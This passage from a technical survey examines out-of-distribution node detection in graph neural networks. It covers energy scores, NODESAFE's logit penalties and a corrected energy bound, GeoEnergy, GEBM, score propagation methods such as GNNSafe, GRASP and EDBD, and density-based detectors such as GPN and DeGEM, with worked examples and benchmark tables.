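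Average AUROC on Twitch rose from 66.8% to 90.0%, mostly because of large gains on the Spanish and French networks. On the Russian network, however, AUROC fell from 87.9% to 79.4%, and FPR95 rose from 44.0% to 90.2%.

Some of the measured improvement may also come from differences in setup, since Yang and colleagues did not rerun GNNSafe. They considered 25 combinations of the two penalty weights, whereas Wu and colleagues searched only three learning rates for GNNSafe. A fairer comparison would train both methods on the same splits and give them similar amounts of tuning.

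Removing one penalty at a time shows that the norm penalty accounts for most of the improvement. The values below are averages over the three Cora tests, and the first row averages the GNNSafe results in the previous table.

| Penalties | Average FPR95 on Cora |
|---|---|
| Neither (GNNSafe) | 47.6% |
| Norm penalty only | 32.1% |
| Sum penalty only | 77.6% |
| Both | 26.0% |

The sum penalty helps when used with the norm penalty, but alone it is much worse than no penalty. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because logit shifts are hard to control when the energy is unbounded. The formula may be another cause. Logits can be negative, and if the mean sum S̄ is negative, the penalty as written rewards differences between nodes.

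On Twitch, the penalties worked better when added after the network had learned to classify well. Adding them at the start, when the logits were still erratic, harmed classification and did not improve detection.

### Checking NODESAFE's energy bound

Yang and colleagues support the norm penalty with a bound. For nodes with C classes and logits of norm M, their Proposition 3.3 bounds the negative energy −E between log C − M/√C and log C + M/√C.

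The lower bound is correct, but the upper bound fails for logits (10, 0). Their norm is 10, so the upper bound for −E would be log 2 + 10/√2, or about 7.76. The actual value is log(e¹⁰ + 1), or just over 10.

The error is in the proof's search for the maximum, which covers only points where all the logits are equal. Equal logits can give the largest sum of exponentials when the norm is small, but when it is large, putting nearly all of the length into one logit gives a larger sum. Once M exceeds √C, the equal point is not even a local maximum. The gap grows with the number of classes. For seven classes and a norm of 10, the stated upper bound is 5.73, but −E can reach 10.

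A looser bound does hold. No logit can exceed M, so the sum of exponentials is at most C times e^M, and

−E ≤ log C + M.

For logits (10, 0), this gives 10.69. Equal norms therefore limit the energy, as Yang and colleagues intended, but with two classes and a norm of 10, −E can still range from −6.4 to 10.0. The norm penalty also applies only to training nodes and does not fix M in advance, so it does not bound the energy of a new OOD node. NODESAFE's experimental results support it more strongly than this proposition does.

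### Normalizing the class weights

GeoEnergy changes how the last layer produces the logits. Without a bias term, each logit is

z_c = ‖w_c‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_c,

where w_c is the weight vector for class c, h is the node's final representation, and θ_c is the angle between them. A large logit may therefore mean that the node points towards the class, or only that one of the two vectors is long. *Geometric Logit Decoupling for Energy-Based Graph Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025), the paper that introduces GeoEnergy, finds that this mixture leads detectors to systematically misclassify OOD nodes with long representations. It also reports that nodes of the same class tend to have representations that point in the same direction.

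GeoEnergy rescales every class weight vector to the same length but keeps the length of h. Cai and colleagues note that this requires no retraining of the GNN.

Suppose two class vectors are at right angles, the first of length 3 and the second of length 1. Nodes m and n both have representations of length 2. The representation of m points midway between the two class vectors, and that of n points along the second, as is typical for members of that class.

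| Node | Logits before | Energy before | Logits after | Energy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m (midway) | (4.24, 1.41) | −4.30 | (1.41, 1.41) | −2.11 |
| n (second class) | (0, 2) | −2.13 | (0, 2) | −2.13 |

Before the rescaling, m looks much more familiar than n only because the first class has a long weight vector. After the rescaling, their energies are nearly equal, and n's is slightly lower.

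Rescaling the class vectors does not remove the effect of a long representation. If m's representation had length 4, its energy after the rescaling would be −3.52, well below n's. Keeping the length makes sense if ID nodes usually have longer representations than OOD nodes, but it is less helpful for the OOD nodes that motivated the method, whose representations are long. The rescaling can also change predictions. It lowers m's predicted probability of belonging to the first class from 94% to 50%. A user who wants to keep the original predictions would have to use the rescaled logits only for detection.

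### Energy far from the training data

The energy of payment d from the first section falls as the payment moves further from the training data, so it looks more familiar. Neither the logit penalties nor weight normalization is designed to solve this problem. Payment a, the everyday purchase, has an energy of −1.89. Payment d, which follows the new fraud pattern and comes from an eight-year-old account, has an energy of −3.50. If that account were sixteen years old, the energy would be −6.47.

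The piecewise affine structure that makes ReLU networks overconfident also lets logits keep growing as the input moves outward. If even one does, the energy falls without limit. Fuchsgruber and colleagues point out that such an energy cannot describe a probability density, because the integral of exp(−E) over all inputs is infinite.

Fuchsgruber and colleagues estimate how likely the total is to be finite by chance. This requires every class's logit to decrease in every region that extends to infinity. If each logit were equally likely to rise or fall in each region, independently of the others, the probability would be (1/2)^(C·L′), where C is the number of classes and L′ is the number of such regions. With seven classes and ten regions, that is about one in 10²¹. This figure is only rough, because logits in neighbouring regions must match at their boundary and so are not independent. But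 the researchers expect the true probability to be even lower, because training pushes some logits up.

Their method, the graph energy-based model (GEBM), adds a penalty for logits that are unusual for their class. For each class, it calculates the mean μ_y and variance σ_y² of that class's logit among the training nodes in the class. The new class energy is

Ê(x, y) = −z_y − γ log N(z_y | μ_y, σ_y²),

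where N is the normal (bell curve) density and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a class has a mean logit of 4 and a variance of 1, and γ is 1. A logit of 4 then gives a class energy of −3.1, a logit of 10 gives 8.9, and a logit of 20 gives 108.9. Without the penalty, these values would be −4, −10 and −20. The penalty grows with the square of the distance from the mean, so it eventually outweighs the linear growth of the logit.

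GEBM also separates the effects of features and links. It first runs the trained network with all links between nodes removed, so each node's logits depend only on its own features. It then computes three energies:

- Independent energy uses the node's logits alone.
- Local energy averages the logits over neighbours and then computes the energy.
- Group energy computes each node's energy and then averages the energies over neighbours.

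The order of averaging and computing the energy matters when neighbours disagree. Suppose two linked nodes have logits (4, 0) and (0, 4), and averaging gives both equal weight. Without the penalty, each node has an energy of −4.02, so the group energy is also −4.02 and looks normal. Averaging the logits first gives (2, 2), and the local energy rises to −2.69 because the nodes disagree. GEBM combines the three energies by taking the log of the sum of their exponentials. The result is close to their maximum, so one high energy is enough to flag a node.

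The largest improvements came on the most unnatural inputs. Fuchsgruber and colleagues trained a GCN without the OOD nodes or their edges, and averaged the results over five data splits with five training runs each. These are the AUROC values on CoraML, a citation network:

| OOD nodes | Energy | GNNSafe | GEBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out classes | 89.9% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Nodes with the lowest homophily | 71.2% | 73.1% | 76.7% |
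| Features replaced by random zeros and ones | 58.6% | 53.4% | 94.5% |
| Features replaced by normally distributed noise | 25.7% | 35.3% | 86.4% |

Plain energy usually ranked nodes with normally distributed noise as more familiar than real papers, the same failure as with payment d, and GNNSafe's averaging did not correct it. On held-out classes, GEBM matched GNNSafe on CoraML and reached 83.6% on Amazon-Photo, compared with GNNSafe's 75.6%. The case for GEBM is therefore stronger when a user expects corrupted or extreme features than when they expect new classes similar to the known ones.

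The gains also depend on the network. On the normally distributed noise, GEBM scored only 54.7% with GraphSAGE and 53.6% with GIN, a network that sums over neighbours, both close to chance. With a graph attention network, GEBM reached 76.5% on the noise but did worse than plain energy on held-out classes (85.0% against 90.2%). These results are consistent with the theory, which guarantees high energy only in the limit as features grow.

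GEBM was also less sensitive to a shift towards nodes with low PageRank. Its averaging assumes that the ID graph is homophilous, so if linked ID nodes usually belong to different classes, averaging their logits can produce a conflict even when no node is OOD.

The method leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged by default, but Fuchsgruber and colleagues also use the energies to make predictions more robust. They treat exp(−Ê) as the amount of evidence for each class and average this evidence over neighbours. A node with extreme features has a high energy for every class, so it contributes almost no evidence to its neighbours. As the share of nodes with noisy features grew, this version stayed accurate, while one using plain energy rapidly lost accuracy.

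## Propagating scores along edges

A node's energy comes from a single set of logits and can be too high or too low by chance. Score propagation is meant to reduce such errors by averaging each node's score with its neighbours' scores after the network has run. It requires no extra training and leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged. It works much less well when ID–OOD mixing is high, because an edge between an ID node and an OOD node usually moves both scores in the wrong direction.

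### GNNSafe's update on six papers

GNNSafe's rule is modelled on label propagation, an older method that spreads known labels along edges. If E⁽ᵏ⁾ lists the energies of all nodes after k steps, Wu and colleagues compute

E⁽ᵏ⁾ = α E⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + (1 − α) D⁻¹A E⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾.

Multiplying the scores by D⁻¹A gives each node the mean of its neighbours' scores, excluding its own. The self-weight α is the share of its own score that a node keeps. GNNSafe uses α = 0.5 and two propagation steps.

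Suppose papers 1, 2 and 3 are ID and papers 4, 5 and 6 are OOD. Each paper links to the other two in its group, and one more edge joins papers 3 and 4.

| Paper | Status | Energy | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ID | −5 | −4.25 | −3.96 |
| 2 | ID | −2 | −3.50 | −3.77 |
| 3 | ID | −5 | −3.83 | −3.54 |
| 4 | OOD | −1 | −2.00 | −2.22 |
| 5 | OOD | −3 | −2.00 | −1.88 |
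| 6 | OOD | −1 | −1.50 | −1.75 |

At first, ID paper 2 has a higher energy (−2) than OOD paper 5 (−3), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 89%. Both neighbours of paper 2 have an energy of −5, so the first propagation step lowers its energy to 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−5) = −3.5. The energy of paper 5 rises from −3 to −2, and the AUROC becomes 100%.

Yet the gap between the mean energies of the two groups shrinks from 2.33 to 2.03 and then 1.81. The ranking improves because the scores within each group move closer together. The scores of papers 3 and 4, at the boundary, move towards those of the opposite group.

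Wu and colleagues' Proposition 2 states that a propagation step lowers a node's energy if its neighbours' mean energy is lower than its own, and raises it if the mean is higher. This follows directly from the formula. They add that propagation can help widen the gap between ID and OOD energies, but the six papers show that the proposition does not guarantee a larger gap.

### Gains over plain energy

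The comparison with unpropagated energy isolates the effect of the averaging fairly well, since the rest of the method is the same. The values are AUROC, without any OOD training data:

| OOD nodes | Energy | GNNSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Twitch, other regions | 51.24% | 66.82% |
| arXiv, later years | 64.20% | 71.06% |
| Cora, artificial graph | 71.73% | 87.52% |
| Cora, interpolated features | 86.15% | 93.44% |
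| Cora, held-out classes | 91.40% | 92.80% |
| Amazon-Photo, held-out classes | 93.81% | 97.35% |
| Coauthor-CS, held-out classes | 95.87% | 97.23% |

Propagation helped in every row. The two largest gains came from Twitch and the artificial graph, where the OOD nodes form separate networks, so averaging cannot mix ID with OOD scores. The gain was only 1.4 points on Cora's held-out classes, where ID and OOD papers can cite each other.

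The Russian network also raises GNNSafe's Twitch average considerably. GNNSafe reached 87.9% there but averaged only 56% on the Spanish and French networks, where plain energy averaged 48%. On arXiv, the FPR95 fell from 90.8% to 87.0%, so the detector still accepted most of the later papers.

Wu and colleagues also applied propagation to the scores of a classifier that ignores edges. On Cora, this made its detection results competitive with those of GNNs, so averaging scores along edges can supply structural information that the classifier lacks.

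### The gap between groups and the noise within them

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, explains how a smaller gap can go with better detection. Let g be the gap between the mean energies of OOD and ID nodes. A share p of each ID node's neighbours are ID, and a share q of each OOD node's neighbours are OOD. In one step:

- The ID mean rises by (1 − α)(1 − p)g.
- The OOD mean falls by (1 − α)(1 − q)g.
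- The gap becomes g[α + (1 − α)(p + q − 1)].

The factor in square brackets is never above 1, since p and q cannot exceed 1. Any improvement must therefore come from reduced noise, meaning the random variation of scores within each group. If a node has d neighbours and the noise is independent, a step multiplies its standard deviation by √(α² + (1 − α)²/d). With four neighbours, the results are:

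| p | q | α | Gap | Noise | Gap relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | × 0.85 | × 0.56 | × 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | × 0.50 | × 0.56 | × 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | × 0.94 | × 0.81 | × 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | × 0.80 | × 0.81 | × 0.99 |

If the scores are normally distributed and the gap starts at one standard deviation, the initial AUROC is 76%. One step at α = 0.5 raises it to 86% in the first row and lowers it to 74% in the second.

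At α = 0.5, the last column equals (p + q)/√(1 + 1/d), so propagation helps when p + q exceeds 1.12 for nodes with four neighbours, or 1.41 for nodes with one. If all nodes have the same number of neighbours and edges form at random, p + q is about 1 regardless of the share of OOD nodes. For example, with 1% OOD nodes, p would be 0.99 and q 0.01.

A high p therefore doesn't mean that propagation will help when OOD nodes are rare. Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent and never link to one another. About 98% of edges then join two legitimate payments, but q is 0 and p is 0.99, so one propagation step makes detection slightly worse.

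The model makes several assumptions:

- All nodes have the same number of neighbours, and all nodes in a group have the same mix of them.
- The noise is independent between nodes and has the same spread in both groups.
- A neighbour's expected energy depends only on whether it is ID or OOD.

The noise in linked nodes' scores is probably not independent, because a GNN has already mixed the nodes' features. If the noise in every pair of the five scores (a node's own and its four neighbours') has a correlation above about 0.6, one propagation step makes detection worse even at p = 0.9 and q = 0.8.

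### Why many steps hurt

Each further step multiplies the gap by the same factor, but the noise falls more slowly each time because the averaged scores already share many inputs. In the favourable case of the model, and in a graph without short cycles, the ratio of gap to noise is 1.52 times its original value after one step and 1.79 times after two. It peaks at 2.04 times after five steps and drops to 1.96 after eight. At p = q = 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.89 times its original value after one step, 0.62 after two and 0.14 after five.

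In a connected graph, all scores eventually approach the mean of the original energies, weighted by each node's number of links. For the six papers, this mean is −2.86. This shrinkage alone would not lower the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. After many steps, though, the small remaining differences reflect the division of the graph that the fewest edges cross. Among the six papers, that division separates ID from OOD, but in a citation network it might separate physics from biology, even if both are ID.

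Wu and colleagues varied the number of propagation steps from 1 to 64 for GNNSafe++, the variant that trains with OOD examples. AUROC rose and then fell, and they attribute the fall to over-smoothing. The best self-weights were moderate, such as 0.5 or 0.7.

### GRASP's theorem

*Revisiting Score Propagation in Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2024) derives conditions under which propagation helps. It assumes that two nodes from the same group (both ID or both OOD) are connected with probability η_intra, and that an ID node and an OOD node are connected with probability η_inter. According to its informal theorem, propagation is likely to help when η_intra is much larger than η_inter, and likely to be useless or harmful when the two are similar or η_inter is larger.

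The formal version is weaker. It takes N_s test nodes from each group and a vector g of scores that are higher for ID nodes, and defines M(g) as the mean ID score minus the mean OOD score. If M(g) > 0 and η_intra − η_inter > 1/N_s, then for some ε > 0 and a constant c,

P(M(Ag) ≥ M(g) − ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−cε²/‖g‖²).

The theorem thus limits the likely loss to ε but does not guarantee a gain. The bound also weakens as the graph grows, because ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared scores of all nodes.

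The theorem uses the plain adjacency matrix A, which sums the neighbours' scores instead of averaging them. Suppose N_s = 1,000, η_intra = 0.004 and η_inter = 0.001. A node then has on average four neighbours from its own group and one from the other, so summing multiplies the expected gap by 4 − 1 = 3. Dividing by the number of neighbours, five, reduces this factor to 0.6, the same as p + q − 1 in the simple model with p = q = 0.8. The gap grows because the scores are summed, which also increases the noise.

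### Adding edges between training nodes

The theorem suggests raising the share of edges within groups, but nobody knows which test nodes are OOD. GRASP (graph-augmented score propagation) therefore adds edges only between labelled training nodes, which are certain to be ID:

1. Take the test nodes with the highest MSP as probable ID nodes and those with the lowest as probable OOD nodes. The default is 5% at each end.
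2. For every training node, divide its number of edges to the probable ID nodes by one plus its number of edges to the probable OOD nodes.
3. Let G be the half of the training nodes with the highest ratios.
4. Add an edge between every pair of nodes in G.
5. Propagate the scores for eight steps on the enlarged graph.

The new edges stabilise the scores of nodes in G. On Cora, G has 90 nodes, so under plain averaging a member with four other neighbours would take about 96% of its new score from G. Test nodes that link to G then receive a stable, ID-like score.

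A second theorem compares two steps of propagation with and without the extra edges. It assumes non-negative scores that are higher for ID nodes, such as MSP. In the first step, every node in G receives the total score of G. In the second, each edge between G and a test node passes this total to the test node. The gap between ID and OOD scores therefore widens if G has more edges to ID test nodes than to OOD test nodes. The theorem does not show that the propagated scores are better than the original scores.

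The all-to-all edges require little computation or memory, because the program can add up the scores in G once per step and give the sum to each member without storing the edges.

### Results on ten graphs

Ma and colleagues held out classes as OOD on five homophilous and five heterophilous graphs. Here GRASP propagates MSP scores, and the values are AUROCs averaged over five training runs.

| Graph | Homophilous | Energy | GNNSafe | GRASP |
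|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Yes | 85.47% | 87.52% | 93.50% |
| Amazon-Photo | Yes | 90.28% | 96.27% | 96.68% |
| Coauthor-CS | Yes | 95.67% | 95.82% | 97.75% |
| Reddit2 | Yes | 44.13% | 31.99% | 98.50% |
| OGB-Products | Yes | 68.13% | 85.66% | 93.79% |
| Chameleon | No | 59.20% | 50.42% | 76.93% |
| Squirrel | No | 45.07% | 35.88% | 61.09% |
| arXiv-year | No | 51.35% | 35.30% | 81.24% |
| Snap-patents | No | 46.03% | 27.35% | 72.13% |
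| Wiki | No | 29.02% | 60.32% | 77.97% |

GRASP had the best result on all ten graphs, while GNNSafe's propagation did worse than plain energy on five of them. GNNSafe's propagation helped on homophilous graphs and hurt on heterophilous ones, with two exceptions. Reddit2 is homophilous but lost 12 points, and Wiki is heterophilous but gained 31.

On Reddit2, Squirrel and Snap-patents, plain energy was already below 50%. If OOD nodes have lower energy on average, propagation can't correct the ranking, because reducing the noise only makes the wrong ranking clearer.

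Most of GRASP's advantage comes from having anchors at all. On the five smaller graphs (Cora, Amazon-Photo, Coauthor-CS, Chameleon and Squirrel), plain propagation of MSP averaged 73.4%. Choosing half the training nodes at random for G gave 81.2%, and choosing them by the ratio gave 85.2%. Even the half with the lowest ratios gave 77.8%. Adding edges among the probable ID and OOD test nodes themselves gave 65.9%, probably because the added edges reinforced mistaken guesses.

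GRASP helps less with OOD nodes that have ID neighbours. Ma and colleagues found that on Cora, it raised detection accuracy from 48.1% to 78.4% for OOD nodes on edges to other OOD nodes, but only from 46.9% to 50.5% for those on edges to ID nodes. On Snap-patents, accuracy for OOD nodes on edges to ID nodes rose from 5.8% to 9.9%. A method with a good AUROC can also miss many OOD nodes at a given threshold. At the usual one, GRASP still accepted 74% of OOD nodes as ID on arXiv-year and 86% on Squirrel.

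The anchors also make a node's score depend largely on how well it connects to labelled training nodes, so a new ID node in a part of the graph without labels may look OOD. Sampling training nodes at random within the known classes would not reveal this weakness.

### How averaging can reverse a ranking

Wang and colleagues found that propagation had opposite effects on two citation networks in TextTopoOOD, the benchmark of text-rich networks. It raised AUROC from 81.60% to 88.45% on Cora but cut it from 76.96% to 37.13% on arXiv. On arXiv, propagation left OOD nodes with lower scores than ID nodes in most pairwise comparisons, whereas a loss of information alone would have moved the AUROC towards 50%.

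At α = 0.5, the simple model can weaken but not reverse a correct ranking of the means, because it multiplies the gap between them by (p + q)/2, which is never negative. A reversal requires a smaller self-weight or a violation of the model's assumptions.

The assumption most likely to fail is that a neighbour's expected energy depends only on its group. Averaging over neighbours counts a hub once for every node that links to it, so a few hubs can outweigh the rest. Suppose nine OOD papers with an energy of −2 each link only to a tenth OOD paper, whose energy is −8, while all ID papers have an energy of −4 and link only to each other. Lower energy indicates ID, so only the hub is ranked wrongly and the AUROC is 90%. After one step at α = 0.5, all ten OOD papers have an energy of −5 and the ID papers stay at −4, so the AUROC falls to 0% even though no edge joins an ID paper to an OOD paper.

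Mixing can have a similar effect if OOD nodes mostly link to ID nodes with extremely low energies. The NODESAFE penalties of Yang and colleagues are meant to limit such extreme energies.

Propagation raised AUROC from 64.2% to 71.1% on Wu and colleagues' yearly split of the arXiv citation network, but lowered it from 51.4% to 35.3% on arXiv-year, which uses the same network with publication periods as the classes. The outcome therefore depends on which nodes are OOD and how they connect, as well as on the graph. The AUROC values alone are not enough to identify the cause of the drop. Where OOD labels exist, a useful check is to compute the mean energy of each group's nodes and of their neighbours. If the in-distribution and OOD groups rank differently on the two measures, hubs or selective linking are a likely cause.

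### Giving similar neighbours more weight

Selective propagation tries to avoid mixing by reducing the influence of neighbours with very different scores. EDBD, the detector that Um, Lim and colleagues (2025) propose in *Spreading Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, does this in two ways. It first gives the edge between nodes i and j the weight

1 / (εR + (1 − ε)|Eᵢ − Eⱼ|),

where R is the range of energies in the graph and ε is between 0 and 1. It then scales each node's weights to add up to one.

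Suppose an OOD node with an energy of −1 has one OOD neighbour at −1.5 and two ID neighbours at −5, with R = 5 and ε = 0.1. The plain mean of the neighbours is −3.83. EDBD gives 68% of the weight to the OOD neighbour, so the weighted mean is −2.61. With a self-weight of 0.5, the node's energy becomes −1.80, compared with −2.42 under the plain mean.

EDBD also reduces the neighbours' share of a node's updated energy when the energies of the node and its neighbours vary more. It multiplies that share by 1 − βσᵢ/σ_max, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the energies of node i and its neighbours, and σ_max is the largest such value in the graph. With β = 1, the node with the largest σᵢ keeps its own energy.

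This protection makes mistakes harder to correct. Paper 2 in the six-paper example is an ID node with an unusually high energy, so EDBD treats the difference between its energy and its neighbours' as a sign of a boundary. With β = 1 and a maximum neighbour share of 0.5, one step moves paper 2 only to −2.31 and paper 5 only to −2.53. This leaves them in the wrong order, which a plain step would have corrected.

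Um and colleagues tested EDBD on OOD nodes that spread through a graph like an infection. A few nodes start as OOD, and each can turn its neighbours OOD with a fixed probability. An infected node receives the features of an OOD sample. The classifier in these tests was a network that ignores edges. The table gives AUROC for the version in which nodes do not recover, averaged over the stages of ten simulated outbreaks. It also gives AUROC for two class-holdout tests with a GCN.

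| Test | Energy | GNNSafe | EDBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading, Cora | 96.36% | 93.45% | 97.54% |
| Spreading, LastFM Asia (social network) | 93.56% | 83.73% | 94.10% |
| Spreading, simulated COVID-19, one starting node | 80.46% | 80.65% | 81.60% |
| Spreading, simulated COVID-19, several starting nodes | 82.66% | 82.21% | 83.29% |
| Held-out classes, Cora | 91.46% | 92.84% | 92.95% |
| Held-out classes, Amazon-Computers | 84.72% | 89.75% | 92.45% |

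In the spreading tests, EDBD mostly avoided the harm from plain averaging, but it beat unpropagated energy by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, less than the standard deviation between outbreaks. Its clearest gain was on Amazon-Computers, where it improved on both alternatives. Most of EDBD's benefit comes from the edge weights. On Cora's spreading test, it scored 97.51% without the second mechanism and 97.54% with both.

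EPGNN, from *Graph OOD Detection via Plug-and-Play Energy-based Evaluation and Propagation* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), computes the weights with a softmax. The edge between nodes i and j has the score 1 − |sᵢ − sⱼ|, where s is the node's energy, and the weight is proportional to e raised to that score. The node itself is included with a score of 1. For the example OOD node at −1, the result is −1.27, which is closer to the original than EDBD's −1.80. However, the rule depends on the scale of the energies. If they all lie within 0.1 of each other, the weights are nearly equal and the rule is close to plain averaging.

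EPGNN also trains the energies with an added loss that rewards agreement between a node's energy and the entropy of its predicted probabilities. On CiteSeer and Coauthor-CS, its data splits assign about 10% of the OOD nodes to training and another 10% to validation, so results on these splits are weaker evidence of how EPGNN handles unseen OOD classes.

Propagation also extends to heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of node or edge, such as film, actor and director nodes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Heterogeneous Graphs via Energy Propagation* (2025) introduces OODHG. Its energy propagation greatly reduced the overlap between ID and OOD energies in some of the plotted data but helped little on IMDB, a film network. The two groups already had similar energies there, and weighting the neighbours more carefully can't separate groups whose scores barely differ.

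### Choosing without OOD labels

Without OOD labels, a user cannot measure p and q, but can estimate them by treating each known class in turn as OOD. The share of that class's neighbours that are also in the class estimates q, and the share of the other nodes' neighbours that are outside the class estimates p. These estimates are more relevant than overall homophily, which is only a partial guide to how ID and OOD nodes mix.

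A fuller test holds one class at a time out of training and compares AUROC with and without propagation. This can reveal effects that edge counts miss, such as hubs that distort their neighbors' scores. If propagation lowers AUROC for several of the held-out classes, the energy score without propagation is the safer default.

Testing on held-out classes is informative only if real OOD nodes connect to the graph in the same way as those classes. Papers from a new research field probably cite each other, which favours propagation. Hijacked accounts may be scattered among ordinary ones, and averaging scores across neighbours would then hide them. For the shop, the decision to propagate scores depends on whether it expects fraud rings or isolated thefts.

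ID nodes alone can show whether there is much noise to remove. With four neighbours and independent noise, one step at α = 0.5 should reduce the standard deviation of held-out ID scores by about 44%. If it hardly falls, the scores of linked nodes are already similar, and propagation would remove little noise while still risking mixing ID and OOD scores. A large fall is encouraging but gives no information about the edges of OOD nodes.

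A user who is still unsure can choose a higher self-weight. In the simple one-step model, setting α = 0.8 reduces the separation by only 1% at p = q = 0.5 and still increases it by 17% in the favourable case. The user can also keep both scores and flag a node if either is too high. The raw score may catch an isolated OOD node, and the propagated score may catch a cluster of mildly unusual ones. If each threshold rejects 2.5% of ID nodes, the two together reject at most 5%.

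Propagation changes the range of the scores, so the threshold has to come from the propagated scores of held-out ID nodes. A node without neighbours has no neighbour mean and should keep its original energy. If the program counts the missing mean as zero, two steps at α = 0.5 turn an energy of −4 into −1, and an ordinary node looks OOD merely because it has no links.

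## Using densities, neighbourhood disagreement and outliers

Propagation cannot correct an energy score that already ranks OOD nodes as more in-distribution than ID nodes. The detector then needs information that the classifier's logits lack. It can estimate how much training data lies near a node, measure how much the node disagrees with its neighbours, or learn from examples of OOD nodes.

### Lack of evidence and conflicting evidence

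A classifier may give a payment a 50% probability of being fraudulent either because its training data contained no similar payments, or because it contained many and half of them were fraudulent. Only the first case suggests that the payment is OOD, but softmax confidence is 50% in both. GKDE (graph-based kernel Dirichlet distribution estimation), a 2020 method, distinguishes the two cases.

The network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each of K classes. Let αₖ = eₖ + 1, and let S be the sum of the αₖ. The predicted probability of class k is αₖ/S. The αₖ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how uncertain the class probabilities are and narrows as S grows. Vacuity, K/S, measures the lack of evidence. Dissonance measures conflict between the evidence for different classes, and for two classes it is twice the smaller of e₁/S and e₂/S.

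| Evidence (legitimate, fraudulent) | Probabilities | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50%, 50% | 1 | 0 |
| (49, 49) | 50%, 50% | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| (98, 0) | 99%, 1% | 0.02 | 0 |

Vacuity was the best of GKDE's measures for detecting OOD nodes. But the notation alone adds nothing to the energy score. If αₖ is simply e raised to the power of the kth logit, then S = exp(−E) and vacuity is K exp(E), which ranks nodes exactly as energy does. What GKDE adds is a training target for the evidence:

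1. For each node and class, it adds up a bell-shaped function of the node's distance in the graph to every labelled node of that class. Nearby labels count for more.
2. It trains the network to classify the labelled nodes and to match these sums.
3. At test time it runs the network several times with random variation, combines the outputs and computes vacuity.

GKDE needs only ID labels, but the repeated runs make it slower than an ordinary classifier. Its target also assigns little evidence to nodes far from any label, so an ordinary node in an unlabelled part of the graph may look OOD.

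### One density per class

Graph Posterior Network (GPN), from 2021, obtains its evidence from the density of the training data:

1. A network that ignores the links turns each node's features into an embedding, a short vector like the representations inside a GNN.
2. For each class, a normalizing flow estimates how densely that class's training nodes fill the embedding space. A normalizing flow is a model that reshapes a bell curve into a more flexible density through reversible steps.
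3. GPN multiplies each density by the class's share of the data and by a fixed total, which gives a count of evidence per class.
4. It averages these counts over the graph, weighting other nodes by their personalized PageRank from the node in question.
5. Adding one to each count gives the Dirichlet parameters.

A density has to integrate to one, so it becomes very small far from the training embeddings. Payment d has an account age outside the training range, so it should receive almost no evidence of its own, whereas its logits keep growing with distance. This works only if the encoder does not map d close to the training embeddings.

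Averaging the counts can still hide such a payment. Suppose d's own counts are (0, 0), its neighbour's are (30, 5), and the neighbour has a weight of 40% in the average. Then d's counts become (12, 2), and its vacuity falls from 1 to 2/16, or 0.125. ID–OOD mixing is therefore a problem for GPN as well.

Neither method consistently beats the simplest baseline. The table gives AUROC from *What Information Matters?*, averaged over the tests on each dataset.

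| Dataset | Softmax confidence | GKDE | GPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.55% | 69.54% | 84.56% |
| CiteSeer | 77.69% | 72.95% | 78.22% |
| PubMed | 78.80% | 78.14% | 78.76% |
| Amazon-Photo | 96.52% | 66.98% | 92.60% |
| Coauthor-CS | 95.74% | 69.24% | 69.89% |
| Twitch | 33.59% | 46.48% | 51.73% |
| arXiv | 63.91% | 58.32% | Out of memory |

GPN gained two points on Cora but lost almost 26 on Coauthor-CS. Bao and colleagues report that on arXiv it needed more than the 24 GB of memory on their graphics card. GKDE looks better in its own tests on held-out classes, with an AUROC of 87.6% on Cora. This is probably because held-out classes are often away from the labelled nodes, as GKDE's distance-based target assumes, whereas the Cora average above also includes artificial graphs and altered features.

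### A separate energy model for embeddings

The classification loss gives energy no reason to rise away from the training data. DeGEM (2025) supplies one by training a separate energy function on node embeddings:

1. A graph encoder combines information from several steps away into an embedding h for each node.
2. A small network assigns each embedding an energy E(h).
3. The method draws artificial embeddings from the current energy model by moving points repeatedly towards lower energy, with some random noise.
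4. Training lowers the mean energy of the real embeddings and raises that of the artificial ones.

If the model assigns low energy to a region without real nodes, the artificial embeddings collect there and training raises the region's energy. Once the artificial embeddings resemble the real ones, raising the energy of the former and lowering the energy of the latter cancel out. Sampling embeddings is much easier than sampling whole graphs, because links are either present or absent and cannot change in small steps.

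DeGEM needs only ID data. Its main drawback is the repeated sampling during training. It does not average energies over neighbours after training, so linked nodes of different classes do not distort one another's scores, which is why it targets heterophilous graphs.

*What Information Matters?* reran DeGEM alongside GNNSafe. With an artificial graph as OOD data, DeGEM's AUROC on CiteSeer was 94.9%, against 79.9% for GNNSafe. With altered features on PubMed, it was 99.6% against 95.2%. On Cora's held-out classes, DeGEM scored slightly lower than GNNSafe, 92.2% against 93.2%. All three graphs are homophilous, so the rerun supports the separate energy model but does not test DeGEM on the heterophilous graphs it targets.

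### Weakening links between suspected groups

OODGAT, the graph attention network of Song and Wang, is designed to reduce mixing while the network computes its representations. It learns a score wᵢ between 0 and 1 for how likely node i is to be OOD. It weights neighbours by the same rule as EPGNN, with w in place of the energy, so the link between i and j has weight 1 − |wᵢ − wⱼ| before softmax.

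Song and Wang intend this rule to block messages between ID and OOD nodes, but softmax makes the block only partial. Suppose the scores are perfect and an ID node has two ID and two OOD neighbours. The node itself and its ID neighbours have raw weights of 1, and the OOD neighbours have raw weights of 0. Exponentiation turns these into 2.72 and 1, so the OOD neighbours still supply 2/10.15, or 20%, of the new representation, half the 40% they would supply under plain averaging.

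Since OODGAT has no OOD labels for training, it learns the scores through three extra loss terms:

- The consistency term rewards agreement between w and the entropy of the predicted class probabilities.
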